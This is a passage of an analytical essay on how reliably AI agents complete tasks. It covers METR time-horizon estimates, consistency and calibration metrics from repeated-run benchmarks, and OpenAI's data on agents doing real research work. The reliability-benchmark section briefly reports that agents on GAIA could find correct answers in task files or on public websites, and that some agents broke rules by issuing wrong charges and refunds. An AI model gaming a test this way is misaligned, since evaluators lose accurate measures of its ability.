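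A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon substantially. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left them out, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.5 had failed one of them on every attempt, and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem. It would still have been reasonable to exclude those tasks and report a much shorter horizon.

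A given ratio of task lengths may also represent different increases in difficulty at different points on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was almost flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

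All four 80% horizons in the table are on that flat stretch. An agent that succeeds about 80% of the time there could have a true 80% horizon of two minutes or thirty, and a slight improvement might raise its horizon from two minutes to thirty. The apparent stall at 20 to 27 minutes during 2025 is therefore very weak evidence that reliability had stopped improving.

Errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans matter less for the gap than for the horizons themselves. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, both horizons double and their ratio stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. In that analysis, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than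 10% in every variation.

METR may have had more skilled people do its harder tasks. This would make the hard tasks look too short compared with the easy ones, and the measured gap would be smaller than the real one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias, and no one else can unless METR releases more data.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Naam gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours.

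The 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. With an 80% horizon of 4 hours, the gap is therefore at least fourfold (or just over fivefold if the 80% horizon is closer to three hours). A fourfold gap would be a return to the old range, but if the true 50% horizon were 40 hours, the gap would be tenfold and would not have narrowed.

The 80% horizon is the more trustworthy of the two, because there are still plenty of tasks around four hours long that can show where an agent starts to fail. It has also grown quickly, from 20 minutes for o3, which METR added to its chart in April 2025, to four hours by May 2026. That is a twelvefold increase in just under 13 months, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. Some of the increase may come from the enlarged suite, which raised o3's 50% horizon by 29%. Assuming the same percentage increase for o3's 80% horizon, the doubling time is about four months.

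Over the same period, the 50% horizon went from about two hours on the enlarged suite to at least 16, doubling every 4.3 months or faster. The two horizons therefore seem to have grown at roughly the same rate over the whole year. But by December 2025, when METR added Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon had tripled while the 80% horizon had risen by only about a third.

The gap is easy to interpret only within a narrow range. The 80% horizon needs to be above about 30 minutes, to clear Fithian's flat stretch, and the 50% horizon needs to be below 16 hours. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, it must be between two and a half and 16 hours to meet both conditions. If horizons double every four months, the best agents pass through that range in less than a year. Until METR has enough long tasks to measure the 50% horizon again, the growth of the 80% horizon is probably a better indicator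 than the gap.

### What each forecast predicts

If reliability gaps are closing smoothly, the 50% horizon should stay around four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, once METR has dealt with the fitting problems, and this ratio should be similar in different kinds of work. An agent might have a 50% horizon of ten hours in programming and one hour in bookkeeping, but its 80% horizon should be about a fifth as long in each, and horizons should be growing in both.

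If the long tail persists, the gap between 50% and 80% time horizons should widen and vary more between kinds of work. It should stay small where developers can grade the results automatically and grow where the work is messy or its results take a long time to judge.

Pooling different kinds of work can hide this. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the other half, with a fivefold gap between its 50% and 80% horizons on each half. Its average success across both halves is 80% at about half an hour and 50% at four hours, so the pooled gap is about eightfold.

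Suppose the next model reaches 64 hours on the first half and makes no progress on the second. The pooled gap rises to about 14, although the gap within each half is still 5. A bookkeeping firm might see a similar pattern if agents became very good at matching payments to invoices but no better at deciding whether a disputed charge is legitimate. The accountant would still have to check every set of books that contained a dispute.

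In that case, the widening would be a real warning, and averaging the within-domain gaps would hide it. Ideally, researchers should report each domain's gap and horizon, and whether horizons in the lagging domains are growing at all.

The evidence so far slightly favors smooth closure. Similar growth in the 50% and 80% time horizons over a year might have a probability of 0.6 under smooth closure and 0.45 under a persistent tail. That likelihood ratio of about 1.3 would raise the probability of smooth closure from 50% to 57%. The ratio can't be much higher, because an agent that always fails a few percent of its tasks would produce nearly the same results.

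### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's newest results on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

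Two of the judgment tasks came from METR's own line of work or close to it. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. This has worked well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes months to confirm. If this explanation is right, agents could keep getting more reliable on checkable tasks without improving much on the rest, and a benchmark made mostly of checkable tasks would show a steady gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons.

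These results are stronger evidence for a persistent tail than the horizon series is for smooth closure, but they come from only two tasks. They also show only that models are weak at judgment now, and smooth closure is compatible with some kinds of work being years behind others, provided all of them are improving. Repeating the same tasks a year later would give much stronger evidence. If coding horizons have grown eightfold by then and METR's staff still can't use any of the evaluations that models design, it will be hard to argue that models are merely behind on this work and will catch up.

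Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has worked on agent reliability, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said much more work is needed. He was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks. Lee had similarly said in April that real tasks often depend on other tasks and people, that goals change partway through, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Harder versions of METR's original tasks would not capture this.

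Company data show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, although Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of about four hours on METR's tasks months earlier.

### Whether 50% is the right bar

Marcus's complaint that nobody has data at 95% or 99% success applies to all of this evidence. A commenter on Marcus's post accepts that 50% success is transformative for a researcher who checks each result, but says that sending output straight to customers requires a success rate between 95% and 99.9%.

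METR's position doesn't really contradict this, since it warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. METR and Marcus differ on whether the trend carries over to higher success rates. Similar growth at 50% and 80% is some evidence that it does, but going from 80% to 99% means eliminating 19 of every 20 remaining failures, and those may be hard to eliminate.

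Another possibility is to replace the fixed percentage with a human-relative horizon, the longest task on which an agent succeeds as often as a skilled person does. This is appealing because people fail too, and a firm deciding whether to replace a reviewer with an agent cares how the two compare. METR's task lengths include only successful human attempts, which makes people look more dependable than they were. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed attempts, agents' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, or about half a doubling.

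The human baseline depends on whom METR tests and how it pays them. The participants lack the background that someone in the job would have, and METR's early pay scheme gave them a reason to quit tasks they might not finish. An accountant who has kept a client's books for ten years would presumably fail much less often, so an agent could outperform METR's participants and still be a poor replacement for the accountant.

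An agent that is as reliable as people on average may also not be reliable enough to work unsupervised. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes more often than five accountants would, so someone would still need to check how the agent's failures cluster.

### Forecasts of the 80% horizon

Forecasts of the 80% horizon show how people read the evidence before they knew the result. One of the boldest came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in its 2025 scenario AI 2027. In August 2025, a reader replying to tdo noted that the scenario's faster-than-exponential line reached four hours at 80% success by the end of that year. GPT-5's 80% horizon had just been measured at 25 minutes. The reader called that result strong evidence against the line and doubted that any model that year would have a horizon eight times GPT-5's.

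The reader was right that the forecast missed its deadline, since Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of only 27 minutes in December 2025. But METR's chart showed a model at about four hours by early May 2026. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of nine at the end of 2025, but only about four months early. When horizons double every few months, a forecast can be far off on task length and still be close on timing, so both errors are worth checking.

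The scenario has been less accurate since. Naam says it had agents completing tasks that take months by November 2026 and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. Nobody has measured anything close to that. Forecasters often estimate newer models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, and says estimates of this kind are 33 and 41 times as long, which implies benchmark horizons of about nine hours and six hours. A month of full-time work is around 160 hours, which is 18 times the higher estimate, or about four doublings.

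Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete 30- to 40-hour tasks. If that refers to 50% success, a fivefold gap would put the 80% horizon at six to eight hours, consistent with the estimates from Epoch's index. However, METR's suite had no tasks over 30 hours in March, and both estimates depend on the old relationship between general scores and horizons still holding. They can't show that the gap is still fivefold, because a change in the gap is one of the things that would break that relationship.

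## Repeated-run experiments on consistency, robustness and calibration

Researchers can run an agent repeatedly on the same tasks to find out whether it fails the same ones every time or different ones each time. A time horizon does not distinguish between the two.

### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

The bookkeeping firm's agent gets the books right for 45 of its 50 companies each month. It might get the same five wrong every month, perhaps because they trade in several currencies. Or its failures might be random, with every company having a 10% chance of wrong books each month, so the companies affected keep changing. The success rate is 90% in both cases.

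Failures that recur on the same cases are easy to route to a person. Once the accountant has found the five companies whose books the agent gets wrong, doing those books by hand takes 30 hours a month, and the other 45 no longer need review. A company whose books were right all year will probably have correct books next month. But rerunning the agent doesn't help, since it makes the same mistake again, and someone still has to check each new client.

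If failures are random, the record is almost no help in judging any one company, but the firm could catch most errors by running the agent twice on every company and comparing the results. If the runs are independent, both are right 81% of the time and exactly one is wrong 18% of the time, so the accountant would have about nine disagreements a month to check. Both runs would be wrong for only 1% of companies, and the comparison would miss those only if the two errors matched. Where software can check whether a result is correct, as a test suite sometimes can in programming, allowing up to three attempts would reduce failures to one in a thousand.

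Real agents fail on some runs of some tasks and on every run of others. METR found that GPT-5 always solved a third of tasks, sometimes solved a third and never solved a third. Luck can't explain this split, because an agent with a 50% chance on every task would pass all of six runs on fewer than 2% of tasks. If GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on the tasks it sometimes solved, two-thirds of its failures were on tasks it never solved, where reruns would not have helped.

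Six runs are too few to show that a task is safe, though. An agent that fails a task 10% of the time still has a 53% chance of passing six times in a row.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges the US standards agency to have evaluators report how much results vary on each task. Without that information, a firm choosing between two agents with 90% success rates can't tell whether an agent keeps failing on the same clients, which the firm could list in advance, or fails at random, which a second run could fix.

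### Scoring repeated runs

A score usually written pass^k counts a task only if all k runs succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing each run of every task, its expected score over eight runs is 0.9^8, or 43%. An agent that always fails the same 10% of tasks and passes the rest scores 90% regardless of the number of runs.

A more generous score, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds. The gap between single-run success and pass@k shows how many solutions an agent can find but doesn't find reliably. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that this gap can motivate further reinforcement learning, because developers can reward the successful attempts to make them more common. The paper also warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what training can achieve. Still, random failures will probably be easier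 to train away than failures that recur on every run, because developers have some successes to reward.

Rabanser and colleagues use a different score for outcome consistency. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate on that task, and its largest possible value is 1/4. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

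The score is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.64 at p = 0.9 and 0.96 at p = 0.99. It equals twice the chance that two runs agree, minus 1. At p = 0.9, two runs agree 82% of the time, so the score is 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64.

This formula replaced a faulty one in the preprint, which, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. *New Paper*, a post about the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Because of the fault, this figure was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

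The corrected score is sensible for comparing today's agents but poorly suited to deciding between the two forecasts. A task that the agent always fails gets a perfect 1, so a failure floor made of such tasks doesn't lower the score. The score also changes little once failures are rare. Cutting failures from 1% to 0.1% raises it only from 0.96 to 0.996, but raises the chance of 100 clean runs in a row from 37% to 90%.

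### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that need web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, with an agent that changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

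Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded each instruction five ways, injected faults into 20% of tool calls, and changed the format of the data and tools. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

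The table shows the twelve metrics and the range of scores on the tracker's leaderboard. Higher scores are better, and a discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range, 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs end the same way | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Action types | Whether runs use similar kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 |
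| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take actions in a similar order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady time and cost are | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail, relative to normal | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Success after format changes, relative to normal | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Success after rewording, relative to normal | 0.76–0.96 |
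| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | How far confidence is from the actual result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen | 0.39–0.88 |

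Overall reliability is the plain average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. The researchers keep safety separate so that good averages can't hide rare but severe failures.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. On GAIA, accuracy improved by roughly 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, according to causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a vendor's post about the 14-model preprint. The preprint's final version adds newer models and reaches the same conclusion. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

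Outcome consistency stayed low, and agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but rewording an instruction could still lower their performance. On τ-bench, rewording had little effect on most leading models, but on GAIA several did much worse, possibly because a small misreading can start an entirely different web search.

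Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, though from a very low level, and stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Compliance with rules also improved. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations.

### Later runs on 2026 models

Newer experiments with more runs show less uniform results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, succeeded on 46% of single runs and had an estimated 12% chance of passing all 20. The newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of single runs and had an estimated 47% chance of passing all 20, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 5.

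GPT-5.2 and Astra differ much more in consistency than in accuracy. GPT-5.2's 20-run score is a quarter of its single-run score, while Astra's is four-fifths. Astra completed roughly half the tasks in every run, but succeeded only about one time in five on the rest.

Not every agent shows this improvement. Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its 20-run score was only 18%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87% and 22% on the same two measures. Choosing an agent by its best attempts would favour Kimi K3, although Astra would be much easier to leave unsupervised.

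The benchmark also shows that the number of runs affects which tasks a model appears unable to solve. GPT-5.2 passed all 20 runs on 44 tasks, failed all 20 on 77 and had mixed results on the other 386. The tasks it never solved accounted for only 28% of its failures, compared with an estimated two-thirds for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. The tasks are different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some tasks that look impossible after six attempts would probably be solved by the twentieth.

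Other tests with three attempts per task showed both patterns. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three when all three attempts had to succeed instead of at least one, and many models failed about half of the tasks on every attempt. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% of one group of tasks right at least once and 31% right all three times. It never succeeded on a second group. In one group, 11 of 13 agents got no task right all three times.

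In another DMAIC-Bench group, Astra solved every task either all three times or not at all. This agrees with its high 20-run score, but three attempts are too few to distinguish 95% reliability from 99.9%.

### How much to read into the lag

A sevenfold difference in slopes overstates how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because accuracy started lower and had more room to rise. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard has 16.7% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.69, and the most accurate has 80% and 0.85. The most accurate agent's gap to a perfect score is 76% smaller for accuracy and 52% smaller for reliability, so reliability still lags on this measure.

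Equal weighting is another problem. Robustness is already near its ceiling, so a third of the overall score can hardly improve. About four-fifths of the reliability difference between those two agents comes from predictability, while consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.77. The leaderboard measures predictability with the Brier score, which gives an agent that always claims certainty a score equal to its accuracy. Such an agent can therefore look more predictable just by failing less often.

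*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the metrics separate and setting a minimum for each before any testing. That seems better for deployment decisions, since excellent handling of broken tools doesn't make up for unpredictable refunds. Rabanser and colleagues chose their metrics before the experiments, which makes it less likely that they picked the ones that showed slow progress.

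Consistency can also fall because an agent has improved. If its success rate on a hard task rises from 0% to 50%, its outcome consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. The leaderboard roughly fits this pattern, with outcome consistency dipping at middling accuracy. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80, mostly because it fails repeatedly. Agents with accuracy between 27% and 72% score 0.55 to 0.73, and the four above 74% score 0.81 to 0.87. The leaderboard covers only 15 agents, and Rabanser and colleagues didn't find the same dip at medium difficulty when they divided GAIA by difficulty level. But the pattern suggests that part of the slow progress in consistency is a stage that agents pass through.

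The evidence also comes from only two benchmarks, each run with one software setup. On τ-bench, a single task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. Errors in the answer key can also distort the results, because an agent that is confidently right but marked wrong looks both overconfident and permanently unable to do the task. Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks improved predictability for almost every agent but did not reliably improve consistency.

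On GAIA, agents could find the correct answers in a task file or on public websites. The team has since blocked this access, but the accuracy slope of 0.21 predates those fixes, so some of the measured gain in accuracy may have come from agents looking up answers.

The index's most important limitation for the two forecasts is that it measures how agents fail rather than how often. Rabanser and colleagues designed it so that greater accuracy would not automatically raise reliability, so a flat reliability score is compatible with a rapid fall in rare failures. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection reaches full reliability in three years, but reject it because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. Like Karpathy's march of nines, that expectation fits smooth closure if the pace of work holds steady. Still, they doubt that language-model agents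 are on course for the 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy they think high-stakes autonomous work needs.

### What each forecast predicts

The clearest test would run the same tasks on several generations of models. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes and never solves, and compares how many times the agent solves each task in different settings. The same method could compare successive models, provided developers could not train on the tasks.

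If reliability gaps are closing smoothly, agents should keep progressing from never completing a task to sometimes completing it, and from sometimes to always. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a 43% chance of succeeding on a task eight times in a row. If its failure rate falls tenfold, that chance should rise to 92%. Sensitivity to wording should also fall, because an agent that fails when a client writes "pls reconcile by fri" isn't dependable at ordinary work.

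A persistent tail could take two forms. Tasks could accumulate in the group that the agent solves only sometimes, with success on each stuck near 95%, which would hold the chance of eight successful runs in a row at about 66%. Or the agent could keep failing a few percent of tasks every time while becoming perfectly consistent on the rest. Outcome consistency would look excellent in the second case, so evaluators also need to count the tasks that no newer model solves.

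The jump from GPT-5.2 to Astra is mild evidence for smooth closure. It might have a probability of 0.5 under smooth closure and 0.4 under a persistent tail, a likelihood ratio of 1.25. The ratio is small because consistency could also improve this much if a persistent tail were made of fixed failures. Results at 99% success on the same tasks in a year or two would be much more informative.

### When an agent can flag its own failures

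A tail of failures is easier to manage if the agent can flag the work that may be wrong. Suppose the bookkeeping agent still gets five companies wrong but marks ten as doubtful, including four of the five. Reviewing ten and redoing four takes 29 hours instead of 55, and 49 of the 50 companies end up with correct books. The agent would still fail the end-of-2030 test because it completed only 90% of the work without help, but most of the firm's problem would be gone.

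To know which companies to check, the firm needs discrimination, which the researchers measure as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. Calibration alone isn't enough. An agent that reports 90% confidence for all fifty companies is perfectly calibrated if it gets forty-five right, but its scores don't show the accountant which five to check.

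Current agents aren't close to catching four of the five bad companies with only ten reviews. That would require a discrimination score of about 0.92, if the confidence scores for right and wrong books follow bell curves of equal width. The highest score on the leaderboard is 0.75, which would mean reviewing about half of the 50 companies. The most accurate agent scores only 0.54, which would mean reviewing about 38.

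Comparing repeated runs can reveal some of the failures that agents don't flag, but only random ones. As agents become more consistent, disagreement between runs will reveal fewer of their mistakes, and the agents' own confidence will matter more.

Pan and colleagues argue that an agent behaves reliably when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the task to a person. Benchmarks that mark every handover as a failure would not show improvement in this behaviour, but if they counted every handover as a success, an agent could score 100% by returning all fifty companies to the accountant. Evaluators would need to report both the share of work the agent keeps and the failure rate within that share.

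## Success rates of agents on real work

OpenAI has published estimates of how often coding agents completed tasks from its own researchers without human intervention. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The two-to-four-hour band roughly matches the 2030 test, which uses tasks that the best agents of late 2026 complete half the time, though the test also covers office work and the tasks here are research at one company. The failure rate in this band fell from 77% to 54% in seven months. If it keeps falling by the same proportion, it will halve about every 14 months and reach about 4% at the end of 2030, between the levels that would indicate smooth closure and a persistent tail. If the odds of success instead keep growing by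 the same factor, agents will reach a 98% success rate around the start of 2029. Two readings seven months apart can't show which extrapolation is better.

### How OpenAI judged the tasks

OpenAI first described its method in September and reported results for January to July. It used an "agentic classifier", presumably an AI agent that reads the record of a session, to judge whether the coding agent had succeeded. It sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken, so the length of a "three-hour task" is uncertain. Success rates generally rose over those months in several length bands.

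OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcomes it could not establish, and it left out any point on its success chart that had fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. These exclusions are reasonable for following a trend at middling success rates, but they become a problem near 100%. Suppose agents succeed on 98% of the tasks with clear outcomes, but a fifth of all tasks have unclear outcomes and agents succeed on only 90% of those. The true success rate is then 96.4%, so the agents would appear to meet the 2030 target while missing it.

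Some failures may also be counted as successes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. A classifier that reads the same record as the researcher could easily miss the same mistakes.

The September and November figures also measure different things. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The November percentages count only tasks that agents completed without intervention. If agents succeed on 60 of 100 long tasks and a person steps in on 35 of those 60, the success rate is 60% on the September measure and 25% on the November measure. Only the November measure is much use for forecasting unsupervised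 delegation. OpenAI also updated its method for the November comparison, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so joining the two series into one line would be a mistake.

How often agents succeed without intervention depends partly on how closely people supervise them. A researcher watching one agent may step in early to correct it when it would have finished the task anyway. A researcher running four at once will probably interrupt each one less. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Some of the rise in unaided success could therefore come from researchers paying less attention to each agent.

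### Estimating horizons from two bands

The time horizons below are rough estimates for real work. They are calculated from OpenAI's four percentages and are not OpenAI's own figures.

METR's logistic curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon h and the slope b, so two bands determine it exactly. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, the natural midpoint of each band is the geometric mean of its ends. That gives 170 minutes for the shorter band and 339 minutes for the longer one. These are exactly one doubling apart, so b is the difference between the log-odds of success in the two bands:

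March: b = ln(0.23/0.77) − ln(0.13/0.87) = −1.21 + 1.90 = 0.69

October: b = ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.16 + 0.62 = 0.46

The 50% horizon is then 170 × 2^(log-odds/b), using the log-odds for the shorter band. The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon halved 1.39/b times.

| Calculated from OpenAI's data | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 133 min | 2.6-fold |
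| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |
| Horizon gap | 4 | 8 | doubled |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than on METR's benchmark over the previous year. The 80% horizon grew much more slowly, at a rate that would double it in about 19 months. At face value, the widening gap is evidence for a persistent tail.

This evidence is weak because agents succeeded less than half the time in both bands, and the 80% horizon lies far outside them. The March and October curves cross at about eight minutes, so the fit implies that the October agents were less reliable than the March ones on shorter tasks, which is hard to believe.

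The result also depends heavily on the success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents had succeeded on 30% of those tasks in October instead of 35%, the calculated gap would have stayed at four and the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16. A worse result on long tasks would have made the agents look more reliable on short ones. A five-point difference could easily be noise if the samples were small. With 50 sessions, the minimum for a point on the September chart, a 35% success rate has a standard error of about seven points.

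Rounding matters less, because the gap widens however OpenAI's whole-number percentages were rounded, from at most 4.7 in March to at least 6.8 in October. The same rounding allows an 80% horizon anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 12 to 21 in October, so the horizon may not have grown at all or may have more than doubled.

Success rates for tasks of 5, 15 and 30 minutes would show, without this extrapolation, whether agents are becoming more reliable on short tasks, where most of the remaining failures should be rare ones.

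### Some kinds of work are much easier than others

Agents' success varies greatly with the kind of research work. The table covers August to mid-October 2026. The rates for technical questions and for training and evaluation environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November data. The rates for the three broad categories come from TechRadar.

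| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

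Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. It has to work with a lot of other software, which may be why agents have difficulty with it even though programming is supposed to be their strongest skill. Agents had higher success rates on communication and analysis, which are less like programming, but they still failed or needed help on 31% of communication tasks and 42% of analysis tasks.

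Success rates vary widely between categories of work, so the overall rate depends heavily on what researchers delegate. In January, the largest category of agent use at OpenAI was writing research and infrastructure code. By August, use had also increased notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two categories with the highest success rates in the table.

A shift like this can raise the average success rate even if the agents don't improve. Suppose agents succeed on 75% of monitoring jobs and technical questions and 27% of difficult coding jobs. If the easier work grows from 10% to 40% of the total, overall success rises from 32% to 46%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so its figures don't isolate changes in capability. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove this selection effect, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour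 coding job are in the same band.

Measured success rates can also hide progress, because people who trust an agent more may give it harder work, which lowers its success rate. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. OpenAI also reports that its researchers delegate more long and high-level tasks than they used to.

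Changes in what users delegate could affect the 80% horizon in particular. A researcher who used to ask an agent to fix a bug, test the fix and write it up in three separate requests may now ask for all three at once. Easy short jobs then become parts of longer ones, and the short requests that remain may be unusually difficult. The success rate on short tasks would then stall even if agents were getting better at each kind of short task.

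The simplest correction is to keep the task mix fixed. OpenAI could calculate the success rate for each combination of task length and kind of work, then average these rates each month using the March proportions as weights. This wouldn't detect researchers choosing harder coding jobs within the same category. A better check would be to save a sample of real tasks from March, with their original files and tools, and run each new agent on them. That would be expensive and would turn real work into a kind of benchmark, but the tasks would still be ones that people had needed done.

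### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses this kind of data to estimate 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These differ from benchmark-based projections by factors of 33 and 41, and he finds that the original AI 2027 scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam describes the chart as very similar to OpenAI's but limited to one period, so it can't show whether Google's agents are improving. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are more reliable than Google's, because Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the tools that agents use, and he mentions no such adjustment for Google. His unadjusted OpenAI horizon must be shorter than 16 minutes, so the two-band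 estimate for October is probably somewhat optimistic.

Naam argues that benchmark results don't match real work because benchmarks need clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and that the mismatch is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend or AI 2027 would predict.

Much of the difference in horizon length may come from how the two sources measure human time. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI and Google estimate how long their own researchers would take, the same job could count as five hours on METR's scale and half an hour on theirs. Naam accepts this but says the discrepancies he found are much larger than tenfold. If the full factor of ten applies, though, the remaining differences are only 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold.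 That is about two doublings, or eight months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

The projections are also longer than anything METR has measured. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of four hours is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google. These ratios are rough because they compare different models at different dates, but they suggest that part of the discrepancy comes from extrapolating the benchmark trend.

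A large but constant discrepancy would only delay the smooth closing of the gap. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace, and Naam himself notes that even a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings. The claim about slow growth matters much more, because timing people differently would change every month's horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged.

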